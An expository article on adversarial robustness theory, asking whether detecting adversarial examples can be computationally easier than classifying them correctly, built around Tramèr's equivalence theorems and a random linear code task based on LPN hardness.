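# Whether detecting adversarial examples can be computationally easier than classifying them correctly

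## Adversarial examples, detectors and efficient computation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly perceptible change to a picture can make an image-recognition network get it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, each time in the direction that raised the network's error. The photograph looked the same to a person, but the network's answer changed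 from "panda" to "gibbon" (reviewed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples as the result of many small changes adding up. Much of a network's computation consists of summing weighted pixel values. If an attacker shifts each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so even ε = 0.007 moves the sum by roughly a thousand times the average weight. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still finds this weakness in most networks of a standard design for images.

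A defender can build either a robust classifier or a detector. A robust classifier must label every input and stay correct under any change up to a fixed size. A detector is a classifier that may also reject an input instead of labelling it. Rejecting seems easier, just as a bank clerk can notice that someone has altered a cheque without working out the original sum. It is less obvious whether rejecting is also easier for a program that has to finish in reasonable time, and the answer depends on the exact definitions.

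### The radius and the distance

The radius, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how change is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three widely used measures. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the attacker may alter every pixel of an image, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The third, which Carlini and Wagner write L0, is the number of coordinates that differ, regardless of how much. For strings of bits, it is usually called Hamming distance.

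In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01, an ℓ2 distance of 1 and a Hamming distance of 10,000. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 by all three measures. The two attacks are the same size in ℓ2, but their sizes differ by a factor of 100 in ℓ∞ and 10,000 in Hamming distance. A claim of robustness must therefore specify the distance measure as well as the radius. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly. Experiments on images mostly use ℓ∞ and ℓ2, while constructions from codes tend to use Hamming distance.

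### Risk, with and without rejection

Suppose that clean inputs x arrive at random, each with a true label y. The definitions below are those of Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, in slightly simpler notation. The risk of a classifier f is the share of clean inputs that it gets wrong:

Risk(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Its robust risk at radius ε is the share of clean inputs for which some change within the radius causes an error. With d for the distance and x̂ for the changed input:

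RobRisk(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

An input counts as an error if f is wrong at even one point within the radius. That point can be the unchanged input, since x̂ may equal x.

A detector g outputs either a label or the rejection symbol ⊥. Its robust risk with detection is

DetRisk(g, ε) = Pr[ g(x) ≠ y, or g(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

Under the first condition, rejecting a clean input is an error. Without it, a program that rejected everything would have a perfect score. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) compared several detectors, all of which caught at least 99% of the adversarial examples. They differed in the share of clean inputs they wrongly rejected, and for the detectors the paper proposes, that share rose with the radius.

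The second condition does not penalise a detector for rejecting an input that differs from a clean one by a tiny, harmless change. A detector could therefore accept only the exact clean inputs and reject everything else. It would have to recognise clean inputs, but it would not have to work out which clean input a changed one came from. If detection is ever computationally easier than correct classification, this is the most likely reason.

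### Why the comparison halves the radius

Every robust classifier f is also a detector at the same radius, one that never rejects an input. If f replaces g in the last formula, the second condition becomes "f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂", because f never outputs ⊥. This condition covers the first, so DetRisk(f, ε) = RobRisk(f, ε). Using f as a detector takes no additional computation, so detection is never harder than robust classification at the same radius.

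Detection can be easier than correct classification, though, for a reason unrelated to computation. Suppose the only clean inputs are the numbers 0 and 3, which are equally common and have labels A and B, and the attacker can move an input by up to 2. The attacker can then move either one to 1.5. Whatever label a classifier gives 1.5 will be wrong for one of the two, so its robust risk is at least 1/2 however long it computes. A detector that accepts only 0 and 3 makes no errors, because the attacker cannot turn one into the other. If the radius is 1 instead, classification becomes trivial, because the label of the nearer clean input is always correct.

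Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial examples at radius ε is equivalent to classifying them correctly at radius ε/2 if computing time is unlimited, although converting either a detector or a classifier into the other uses a search that can take exponential time. A fair test of computational difficulty therefore compares the two tasks at those radii.

### Efficient algorithms and hardness assumptions

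An algorithm is efficient, in the usual theoretical sense, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. For example, a brute-force search might try every string within a given Hamming distance of a 1,000-bit input. At radius 3 there are about 167 million such strings, which a computer can check, but at radius 100 there are more than 10¹³⁹. This search is efficient if the radius stays fixed as inputs get longer, but not if the radius grows in proportion to them. Polynomial time is a crude standard, since an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps also meets it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) acknowledge this in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, but use the standard because they are interested in broad differences.

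Producing an efficient algorithm proves that one exists, but proving that none exists is harder. The central open problem here is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971.

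Turning a detector into a classifier is slow because it requires searching for a nearby input that the detector accepts. Checking a candidate is quick, since it only requires running the detector and measuring the distance. If P equalled NP, finding such an input would also be quick (for inputs in digital form), so the conversion would run in polynomial time and there could be no computational gap between detection and classification. An unconditional proof of a gap would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. Until P ≠ NP is proved, every claimed gap must rest on an unproved hardness assumption.

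Cryptography has the same limitation. Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring the product seems hard, but benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that basically no problem is provably hard in the sense cryptographers need. The assumption that matters most for detection is that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. LPN uses a public table A of random bits, with n rows and m columns. Adding some randomly chosen rows column by column, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives a codeword of a random binary linear code. A small share of the codeword's bits are then flipped. LPN is the problem of telling this noisy codeword from a string of m coin flips, given A.

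If no bits are flipped, the standard method for solving linear equations solves the problem quickly. But when a constant share of the bits are flipped, the best algorithms that Degwekar and colleagues cited in 2019 take time 2^(n/log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent, which is not much better than trying all 2ⁿ choices of rows.

If LPN is hard, noisy codewords and random strings are computationally indistinguishable. Formally, two families of distributions Xₙ and Yₙ have this property if, for every polynomial-time algorithm D that outputs 0 or 1,

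| Pr[ D(Xₙ) = 1 ] − Pr[ D(Yₙ) = 1 ] | ≤ negl(n)

where negl(n) is a quantity that eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. The quantity 2⁻ⁿ qualifies. The quantity 1/n¹⁰ does not, because an efficient algorithm could repeat a test with that advantage on fresh samples until it was nearly certain. Two distributions can be indistinguishable in this sense and still barely overlap. With m = 8n and a tenth of the bits flipped, fewer than one string in 2³ⁿ is a noisy codeword at all. A computer with no time limit could compare a string with every codeword and almost never be wrong.

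Theorists show that one problem is as hard as another by reduction, a procedure that turns a solution to the first into a solution to the second. An efficient decoder, a program that recovers the chosen rows from a noisy codeword, could be used to solve LPN. The solver would run the decoder on a string, add up the rows it returns, and count the places where the sum and the string differ. The count is small for a noisy codeword but large for a random string, because almost surely no codeword lies that close to it. So if LPN is hard, decoding must be hard too. This argument requires the other steps to be efficient as well. A reduction that took exponential time would only give an exponential-time algorithm for LPN, which already exists, so it would not show that decoding is hard.

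Assumptions of this kind can fail. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) describes another Anthropic result, an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles meant to withstand quantum computers. A gap that depends on a problem being hard would disappear if the problem turned out to be easy.

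### Where the limit on computation falls

"No efficient robust classifier" can mean that no efficient algorithm can learn one from labelled examples, or that no robust classifier can label inputs efficiently. Degwekar and colleagues built tasks of both kinds. In some, robust classifiers exist but all of them are slow. In others, a fast robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn it because its speed depends on a secret (a "trapdoor") that the examples do not reveal. An impossibility claim about labelling is stronger, because it has to rule out every fast program, including one that contains a short hint that took centuries to compute. Tramèr's conversion concerns labelling, since it starts with a trained detector and takes exponential time only when it classifies an input.

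Whether a defence is possible can depend on how much computation the defender does after seeing the inputs. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study defenders that flag suspicious batches of inputs, with no fixed radius. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task in which the defender must generate one of many valid answers. A defender with a training budget of order S can withstand attackers with a budget of the same order if it does roughly √S further work after seeing the inputs. No defender with that training budget succeeds if it must publish a fixed model that runs in far less than √S time.

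The formulas above use "for some x̂", which assumes an unbounded attacker who finds a damaging change whenever one exists. Degwekar and colleagues object that adversarial examples are much less worrying if nobody can find them efficiently. They therefore call a task hard only if a single efficient attack leaves every efficient classifier doing no better than random guessing between two labels. Their convention suits impossibility results, which are stronger when a bounded attacker is enough to prove them, whereas a defence is stronger if it holds against an unbounded attacker.

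Tramèr named an efficient reduction between detection and classification as the main open problem, and thought it implausible, at least by the same method. A single task with a large enough gap between efficient detection and efficient classification would rule out such a reduction in general. The equivalence theorem guarantees that this task would have a robust classifier, though a slow one. A task here consists of a distribution of labelled inputs for each length n, a distance and a radius ε. When labelling time is limited and the attacker is unbounded, the question is whether there is a task for which some polynomial-time detector g has DetRisk(g, ε) close to 0, while every polynomial-time classifier f has RobRisk(f, ε/2) far from 0.

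## The proof that detection and classification are nearly equivalent, and its slow step

Tramèr proved the equivalence in two theorems, one for each direction. Both rely on a search, and detection can be computationally easier than classification only where no fast method can replace that search.

### From a detector to a classifier

Theorem 4 starts from a detector g that works at radius ε and builds a classifier f. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have changed, f works as follows:

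1. Run g on x̂. If g outputs a label, output the same label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within distance ε/2 of x̂ that g accepts. If there is one, output g(x′).
3. If there is none, output a random label.

In the earlier example, the clean inputs are 0 (label A) and 3 (label B), an attacker can move an input by up to 2, and the detector accepts only 0 and 3. Given 0.8, f searches between −0.2 and 1.8, finds 0 and outputs A. Given 1.5, it finds nothing between 0.5 and 2.5 and has to guess. A wrong guess is acceptable here because f only has to be right within ε/2 = 1 of a clean input, and 1.5 is 1.5 away from both.

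The theorem is that f is at least as good as g, at half the radius:

If Risk(g) = α and DetRisk(g, ε) = β, then Risk(f) ≤ α and RobRisk(f, ε/2) ≤ β.

To prove the second bound, take a clean input x with label y, and suppose that f gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the wrong label came from step 1, then g itself mislabelled x̂, which is well within ε of x. If it came from step 2, then g mislabelled x′, and the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

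d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

An attacker with radius ε could therefore have changed x directly into x′ and fooled g. If the wrong label came from step 3, then g rejects everything within ε/2 of x̂, including x. Rejecting a clean input also counts as an error. In every case, g fails on x at radius ε. Since f fails only on clean inputs where g also fails, f's robust risk cannot be higher than g's.

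The first bound is simpler. When g accepts a clean input, f outputs the same label as g. Rejecting a clean input already counts as an error for g, while f may still find the right label by searching.

The proof works for any distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Some realistic attacks, such as adversarial patches, have no such distance. In a patch attack, the attacker can change one connected block of pixels at will, for example by placing a printed sticker in view of a camera, and researchers usually measure the attack by the size of the block. A small patch in the top left corner followed by another in the bottom right produces an image that no single small patch could produce. Two attacks of size ε/2 therefore do not combine into one of size ε, and Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

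### The likeness to error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the construction with minimum distance decoding, a standard way to correct errors in messages sent over a noisy line. A code is a set of strings, called codewords, that the sender may transmit. The receiver detects errors by checking whether the received string is a codeword, and corrects them by replacing it with the nearest codeword.

The code with two codewords, 000 and 111, shows where the factor of two comes from. One or two flipped bits never turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver always notices them. But the receiver can correct only one flip, because 110 could be 111 with one bit flipped or 000 with two. In general, if a code can detect ε errors, its codewords are more than ε apart. No string is then within ε/2 of two codewords, so after up to ε/2 flips the nearest codeword is the one the sender transmitted.

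In the comparison, clean inputs are the codewords and an adversarial example is a noisy message. The match is imperfect because a detector may accept many inputs around each clean one, and the search may find several of them. If g is robust on x, it correctly labels every accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, so f can use any of them, not just the nearest.

Codes also show why the search might be harder than the check. Many codes consist of all the strings that satisfy certain equations. Testing a string against the equations is quick, but finding the nearest string that satisfies them can take far longer.

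### From a classifier to a detector

Theorem 5 proves the converse by building a detector g for radius ε from a classifier f that is robust at radius ε/2. Given x̂, the detector runs f and then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that f labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it outputs f's label.

In the example, f can pick the nearer of 0 and 3, so its label changes at 1.5. The detector g rejects everything between 0.5 and 2.5. If the attacker moves 0 to 2, f outputs B, but g rejects 2 because f labels 1.4 as A and 1.4 is within distance 1 of 2.

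Suppose f is robust at ε/2 on a clean input x with true label y. Then f labels every input within ε/2 of x as y, so the search around x finds no disagreement and g labels x correctly. Now suppose g accepts some x̂ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label ŷ. Then f must output ŷ everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. Let x* be the point halfway between x and x̂, which is within ε/2 of both. Then f must label x* as both y and ŷ, which is a contradiction. Hence Risk(g) and DetRisk(g, ε) are both at most RobRisk(f, ε/2).

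Tramèr states Theorem 5 for an arbitrary metric, but the theorem can fail when no point lies halfway between two inputs. For example, suppose that an input is a single bit, its label is the bit itself, and distance is Hamming distance. At radius 1/2 the attacker can't change the input, so a perfect robust classifier exists. At radius 1 the attacker can turn either clean input into the other, so every detector has a risk of at least 1/2.

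The problem is small in practice. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance between points with real-valued coordinates, the midpoint between them always works. For Hamming distance, a halfway string exists whenever ε is an even whole number, because flipping half of the differing bits produces one. If ε is odd, rounding ε/2 up to the next whole number is enough.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues state the condition explicitly in *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023). They describe the attacker by a set U of allowed changes, and write U^(1/2) for a set of smaller changes that, applied two in a row, produce exactly the changes in U. Theorem 4 requires that two small changes never go beyond U, and Theorem 5 requires that every change in U split into two small ones. Their own defence, which also trains on the unlabelled test inputs, requires U to split into thirds.

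Searching the full radius ε avoids midpoints, but then the advantage disappears. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proposes a detector of this kind, called Counter-Attack. It flags an input x̂ if an attack on the classifier f finds an input within ε of x̂ that f labels differently. If an attacker turns x into a wrongly labelled x̂, then x itself is such an input, so Counter-Attack flags x̂, and the proof doesn't need the triangle inequality.

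However, Counter-Attack also rejects a clean input whenever f gives a different label to some point within ε of it. Its robust risk with detection is therefore exactly RobRisk(f, ε), the same as when f is used as a detector that never rejects. Counter-Attack only changes the kind of error, from a wrong label under attack to a rejected clean input. Theorem 5 does better because its search covers half the radius, so f only needs to be robust at ε/2.

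### What the conversions keep

Both constructions leave training alone, so they need no more training examples than the original program did.

Some known limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a high robust risk. Their proof covers every classifier, including the slow ones that Theorem 4 produces. If every classifier with a clean risk of at most α has a robust risk of at least β at radius ε, then every detector with that clean risk has a robust risk with detection of at least β at radius 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives the detector's radius as ε/2, but Theorem 4 yields 2ε.) Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robust classification can require more training data than ordinary classification, and Tramèr extends this result to detectors in the same way.

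The classifier from Theorem 4 is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the detector it came from, but the detector from Theorem 5 can be much less accurate than its classifier because it rejects every clean input that is too close to the classifier's decision boundary. If f labels 95% of clean inputs correctly but is robust at ε/2 on only 70%, the detector labels only 70% correctly.

What both constructions give up is running time.

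### The cost of the search

Suppose that inputs are strings of m bits and that the search in Theorem 4 may flip up to k = ε/2 of them. Trying every possibility means running the detector on

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)

strings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of m. For a fixed k this grows like m^k. With 1,000-bit inputs and a detector that takes a thousandth of a second per run, the cost is as follows:

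| Detector's radius ε | Bits the search may flip | Strings to try | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 500,501 | 8 minutes |
| 6 | 3 | 167 million | 2 days |
| 8 | 4 | 42 billion | 16 months |
| 10 | 5 | 8.3 trillion | 260 years |
| 100 | 50 | about 10⁸⁵ | about 3 × 10⁷⁴ years |

In theory, exhaustive search takes polynomial time in all but the last row, because the radius ε stays fixed as inputs get longer. Theorem 4 then turns every efficient detector into an efficient classifier, so for bit strings under Hamming distance, a computational separation requires a radius that grows with the input length m. Even a radius that grows as the logarithm of m makes exhaustive search take longer than any polynomial in m. If the search may flip 5% of the bits, there are roughly 2^(0.29m) strings to try.

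Under ℓ∞ distance, a small radius does not make the search practical, because the attacker may change every coordinate. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values per image. At ε = 8/255, the search may move each value by up to four steps in either direction, which gives nine options per value and about 10²⁹³¹ possible images.

These figures are for the crudest search, and a detector with a simple structure may allow a much faster one. If the detector accepts only a short list of inputs, f can check each of them. If the accepted inputs are the codewords of a code with a fast decoder, f can use the decoder to search. If they form a few convex regions (regions without dents or holes), standard optimisation methods find the nearest point. A deep neural network generally has no such structure, and Tramèr describes the search in that case as an intractable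 non-convex optimisation problem. For Theorem 5, Marro and Lombardi point to a 2019 result by Awasthi and colleagues that, when a classifier depends only on the sign of a quadratic polynomial, a polynomial-time algorithm can either find an adversarial example or prove that there is none.

An incomplete search can also be useful, but its failures have different effects in the two theorems. In Theorem 4, any accepted input the search finds gives the right label (if g is robust on x), so the only risk is finding none and having to guess. In Theorem 5, a search that misses a differently labelled input may let an adversarial example through. A defender can avoid this with a certified classifier, which comes with a method for proving that its label stays the same throughout a given radius. The detector accepts an input only when the proof succeeds. This is efficient and safe, but Tramèr notes that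 it may reject more inputs than the exact search would, because the method sometimes fails to prove that the label stays the same even when it does.

Incomplete searches can come close to the exact answer on small networks. Marro and Lombardi ran a pool of seven quick attacks on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and compared the results with an exact solver's. The nearest adversarial example the attacks found was on average 2% to 5% further away than the true nearest one. A faster version of the attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer, while the main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

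That is encouraging for Theorem 5 but less informative about Theorem 4. Marro and Lombardi started their searches from ordinary test images. The search in Theorem 4 starts from a point the attacker has picked, and an attacker who knows the search method can look for a point where it fails.

### Why a proof of a gap would settle P versus NP

The yes-or-no version of the search in Theorem 4 is to decide whether a detector g accepts any input within a distance r of a given input x̂. If g is efficient, this problem is in NP, because any accepted input x′ within that distance proves that the answer is yes and can be checked quickly. Marro and Lombardi prove the equivalent result for the search in Theorem 5, provided that inputs have a fixed size and precision, as ordinary image files do.

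If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could decide whether g accepts any input within r of x̂ that begins with a given string of bits. f could use this algorithm to build x′ one bit at a time. It would first check whether g accepts such an input beginning with 0, fix the first bit as 0 if so and as 1 otherwise, and then go on to the second bit. After about m checks it would have all of x′ and could output g(x′). Every efficient detector at radius ε would then yield an efficient classifier at ε/2 with no higher robust risk. An unconditional proof of a separation would therefore also prove P ≠ NP.

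The argument so far assumes an unbounded attacker, and Theorem 4 can fail for a bounded one. A detector may be safe in practice because nobody can find the inputs that would fool it in reasonable time. But f would find those inputs by exhaustive search and copy their wrong labels. If P = NP, the attacker could run the same fast search as the classifier and use the results to fool the detector. P = NP would therefore rule out a separation for bounded attackers as well.

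In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP in which variables can take values such as fractions instead of just 0 and 1. Many experts saw that result as a prerequisite for settling P versus NP, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, but it leaves the question open. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, point out that even a proof of P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use. In that case, the search would still be too slow in practice, even though the theoretical separation between detection and classification would disappear.

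P ≠ NP would not be enough to prove that a separation exists, because a separation requires classification to fail on a noticeable share of typical inputs. Marro and Lombardi show in Theorem 5 that the search can be as hard as any problem in NP when the classifier is a ReLU network, a common type of neural network built from sums, multiplication by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network can compute any logical formula, so an algorithm that always found a nearby change of label could also solve logic puzzles known to be as hard as anything in NP. But this result concerns the worst case, so P ≠ NP would imply only that every fast algorithm for the search fails on some inputs.

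The label can be easy to find even when the search is hard. Suppose the first part of each clean input repeats its one-bit label ε + 1 times, and the rest is the solution to a difficult puzzle. A detector could accept only inputs with a consistent first part and a correct solution. Finding an accepted input near a damaged one may then be very hard, because it requires repairing the solution. But a classifier can ignore the puzzle and take a majority vote over the first part, which ε/2 flips cannot overturn. To prove a separation, one must therefore show that no efficient algorithm can find the label, even one that never searches. Cryptographic assumptions such as the hardness of LPN are better suited to this than P ≠ NP, because they concern randomly drawn problems.

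### Could a faster conversion exist?

Tramèr states that Theorem 4 does not extend computational hardness results from classifiers to detectors. Bubeck and colleagues (2018) and Garg and colleagues (2020) built artificial tasks for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. Theorem 4 would turn an efficient detector for one of these tasks into a slow robust classifier, which would not contradict the hardness results because they rule out only fast ones. These tasks are therefore natural places to look for a computational separation between detection and classification, but someone would still have to check whether each one has an efficient detector.

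An efficient reduction would rule out that possibility, but a counting argument supports Tramèr's view that his method is unlikely to yield one. Suppose the clean inputs are 2^(m/10) random strings of m bits, each labeled by a coin flip, and the detector accepts exactly those strings. Almost certainly, every two of them differ in more than m/10 bits, so the detector makes no errors at ε = m/10.

Now a classifier receives one of these strings with m/20 bits flipped at random, and it can submit strings to the detector but cannot see how the detector works. It learns nothing about the label until it submits the original string, which is one of roughly 2^(0.29m) candidates. A polynomial number of training examples does not help, because every string has its own coin flip. So even if P = NP, an efficient conversion cannot treat the detector as a black box, as Tramèr's slow conversion does, and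 would have to use the detector's inner workings. The example does not itself separate detection from classification, because no efficient detector could store such a long random list.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove an equivalence for classification tasks that does preserve running time, but they study a different problem. Their "mitigation" program has to correct the model's wrong answers, but it may also flag inputs as suspicious. Because it doesn't have to label every input, it can avoid the slow search in Theorem 4.

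Tramèr doubts that slow computation helps much with ordinary images. He knows of no way to use it to make classifiers more robust, and cites evidence that they are limited by data rather than computing power. He therefore distrusts detectors whose reported results would imply a slow classifier far better than any known one, as 12 of the 14 he examined did. He also presumes that human vision copes with small changes to natural images, so an efficient way to label them robustly would already exist. If he is right, any computational gap for such images lies in learning a robust classifier rather than in running one.

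## A task built from random codes: easy to detect, hard to classify

Under a cryptographic assumption, some artificial tasks have a fast detector but no fast robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues published one such task in 2019 to show that robust classification can be impossible for every fast program. They considered only classifiers that must label every input, so the detector below is derived from their theorems but is not a result they published. The detector needs little more than linear algebra.

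### A code and its mirror image

Class 0 in this task is a random linear code, and class 1 is the same code with every bit flipped. A toy version has four inputs of eight bits each:

- Class 0: 00000000 and 11110000
- Class 1: 11111111 and 00001111

An attacker needs at least four flips to turn a string of one class into a string of the other, for example 00000000 into 00001111. A detector that accepts only these four strings therefore catches any attack of up to three flips. A classifier can correct only one flip. It can safely label 00001000 as class 0, because the nearest class 1 string is three flips away. But 00001100 is two flips from both 00000000 and 00001111, so either answer could be wrong.

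The detector can check whether a string's first four bits are all equal and its last four bits are all equal. A string belongs to one of the classes exactly when both conditions hold, and its label is then its last bit. A list of the four strings would work just as well in this toy case, but a full-size code contains far too many strings to list.

The full task uses a random code, as in LPN, with a public table A of n rows and m = 8n columns. Each input is a random codeword, with every bit flipped if the input belongs to class 1. The toy version has n = 1, and the single row of its table is 11110000.

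The distance between the classes follows from a short calculation. If c and c′ are codewords, the class 0 string c and the flipped version of c′ differ exactly where c + c′ has a 0. Since c + c′ is itself a codeword, the classes are as far apart as the smallest number of zeros in any codeword. Every codeword except the all-zero one behaves like m coin flips. About 2^(H(δ)m) of the 2^m possible strings have at most δm zeros, where

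H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

The code has 2ⁿ codewords, so codewords with as few as δm zeros first appear when n + H(δ)m = m. For m = 8n, H(δ) = 7/8 and δ ≈ 0.295. With n = 1,000 and m = 8,000, the classes are about 2,360 flips apart.

### Why every fast classifier fails

Theorem 5.6 of Degwekar and colleagues assumes LPN with preprocessing, a stronger version of the LPN assumption. An algorithm with unlimited time processes the table A and outputs a hint of polynomial length. A fast algorithm then receives A, the hint and a string, and must determine whether the string is a noisy codeword or random coin flips. The assumption is that no such pair of algorithms does noticeably better than guessing when the noise flips a constant share of the bits. The proof needs this stronger version because it must rule out every fast classifier, including any with such a hint built in.

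The attack in the theorem is very simple. The attacker flips t randomly chosen bits, without looking at the classifier at all. Now take any fast classifier R, and let the hint be R itself. Write c for a random codeword, e for the attacker's flips, r for a string of coin flips and **1** for the string of all ones. The proof compares how R behaves on four kinds of input:

c + e ≈ r ≡ r + **1** ≈ c + e + **1**

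1. The left end is an attacked class 0 input. It is a noisy codeword, so R must output 0 about as often on it as on coin flips. Otherwise R could tell the two apart and break the assumption.
2. Flipping every bit of a string of coin flips gives another string of coin flips, with exactly the same distribution.
3. The right end is an attacked class 1 input, which is a noisy codeword with every bit flipped. An algorithm that could tell it from coin flips could also break the assumption, by flipping every bit before running R.

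So R outputs 0 with nearly the same probability p on attacked inputs of both classes. It correctly classifies about a fraction p of the attacked inputs from class 0 and 1 − p of those from class 1, so its average accuracy over the two classes is about 1/2. Its robust risk at radius t is therefore at least 1/2 minus a negligible amount.

Degwekar and colleagues state the theorem for a radius of 2n, with t = 2n − 1, which is too large for a comparison with detection. For n = 1,000, this radius allows 2,000 flips, more than half of the 2,360 that separate the classes. An unbounded attacker could then move an input halfway to the other class, which defeats any classifier, however long it runs.

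The proof does not depend on the value 2n. The assumption covers any constant noise rate, so the attacker can flip t = n bits instead, which is one bit in eight. This radius of 0.125m is less than half of 0.295m, so a slow classifier that finds the nearest codeword makes no mistakes, while every fast classifier still does no better than guessing.

### A detector made of parity checks

A parity check requires the bits at a chosen set of positions in the input to add up to 0 (with 1 + 1 = 0). In the toy version, "the first bit equals the second" is a parity check on the first two positions. For a linear code with n independent rows of length m, it takes m − n such checks to single out the codewords.

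One can choose these checks so that all but one of them cover an even number of positions. Flipping every bit of a string does not change the result of an even check, so clean inputs of both classes pass all m − n − 1 of them. The remaining check covers an odd number of positions, and it gives 0 on class 0 and 1 on class 1. The detector works as follows:

1. Evaluate the m − n − 1 even checks. If any of them fails, reject the input.
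2. Otherwise output the result of the odd check as the label.

Training is also easy. The learner flips every bit of the class 1 examples, which turns them into ordinary codewords. It then runs Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, on all the examples. With n = 1,000, the chance that 1,020 examples fail to determine the whole code is less than one in a million. The learner can then use the same method to compute the checks from the code.

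For n = 1,000, the detector has 6,999 even checks and one odd one. Evaluating them all on an 8,000-bit input requires at most 56 million single-bit operations, which take a laptop a fraction of a second. The detector accepts only the codewords of the two classes. With probability greater than 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ over the choice of the random table A, any two of these codewords are more than 2,000 flips apart. When they are, an attacker who flips between 1 and 2,000 bits of a codeword always produces a string the detector rejects, and the detector's robust risk with detection is zero at ε = 2,000.

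The guarantee depends only on the distance between strings, so it holds however much computation the attacker uses. The detector also needs no secret information, so the attacker may know the whole code and every check. This guarantee is stronger than that of the tamper detection in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), which relies on digital signatures that an attacker with unlimited computation can break.

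The corresponding classifier has to cope with 1,000 flips. Since 1,000 is less than half of 2,360, only one class has a codeword that close to the attacked input, and exhaustive search will find it. The trouble is the cost:

| Program | Method | Work for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, up to 2,000 flips | Evaluate 7,000 checks | 56 million bit operations |
| Classifier, up to 1,000 flips | Try every string within 1,000 flips, as in Theorem 4 | about 2⁴³⁴² strings |
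| Classifier, up to 1,000 flips | Compare the input with every codeword of both classes | 2¹⁰⁰¹ codewords |
| Classifier, up to 1,000 flips | Guess a set of undamaged positions | about 2²⁰⁷ guesses |

The last method is Prange's algorithm of 1962, which picks 1,000 of the 8,000 positions at random. If the attacker changed none of them, solving 1,000 linear equations reveals which rows of A went into the codeword, and the algorithm can confirm the answer by counting how many bits of the input differ from that codeword. Each guess takes little computation, but only about one in 2²⁰⁷ avoids all of the attacker's 1,000 flips. At a billion billion guesses per second, the search would take more than 10³⁶ years.

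The checks reliably detect errors but do not help to correct them, because a typical check covers about half of all positions, some 4,000 bits. After 1,000 random flips, the number of flipped bits among those positions is as likely to be odd as even, so each check fails with probability one half. A detector needs only one of the thousands of checks to fail, but a classifier has to work out the label from the pattern of failures, which looks random.

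Checks that cover only a few positions would be much more useful to a classifier, because most of them would miss most of the flips. But in a random code of this size, every check covers roughly 140 positions or more. After a random attack of 1,000 flips, each check beats a coin toss by less than 2⁻⁵⁶. A classifier would need to average more than 2¹¹² of them to get a clear answer, far more than any computer can store.

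If LPN with preprocessing is hard, robust detection is computationally easier than robust classification on this task. One detector that is fast to train and run has zero robust risk at radius m/4, even against an unbounded attacker. Every fast classifier has a robust risk of about 1/2 at the smaller radius m/8, even against an attacker who flips bits at random. After Gaussian elimination the learner knows both classes completely and can generate unlimited fresh examples, so the gap is not due to a lack of data.

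### When a robust classifier exists but nobody can learn it

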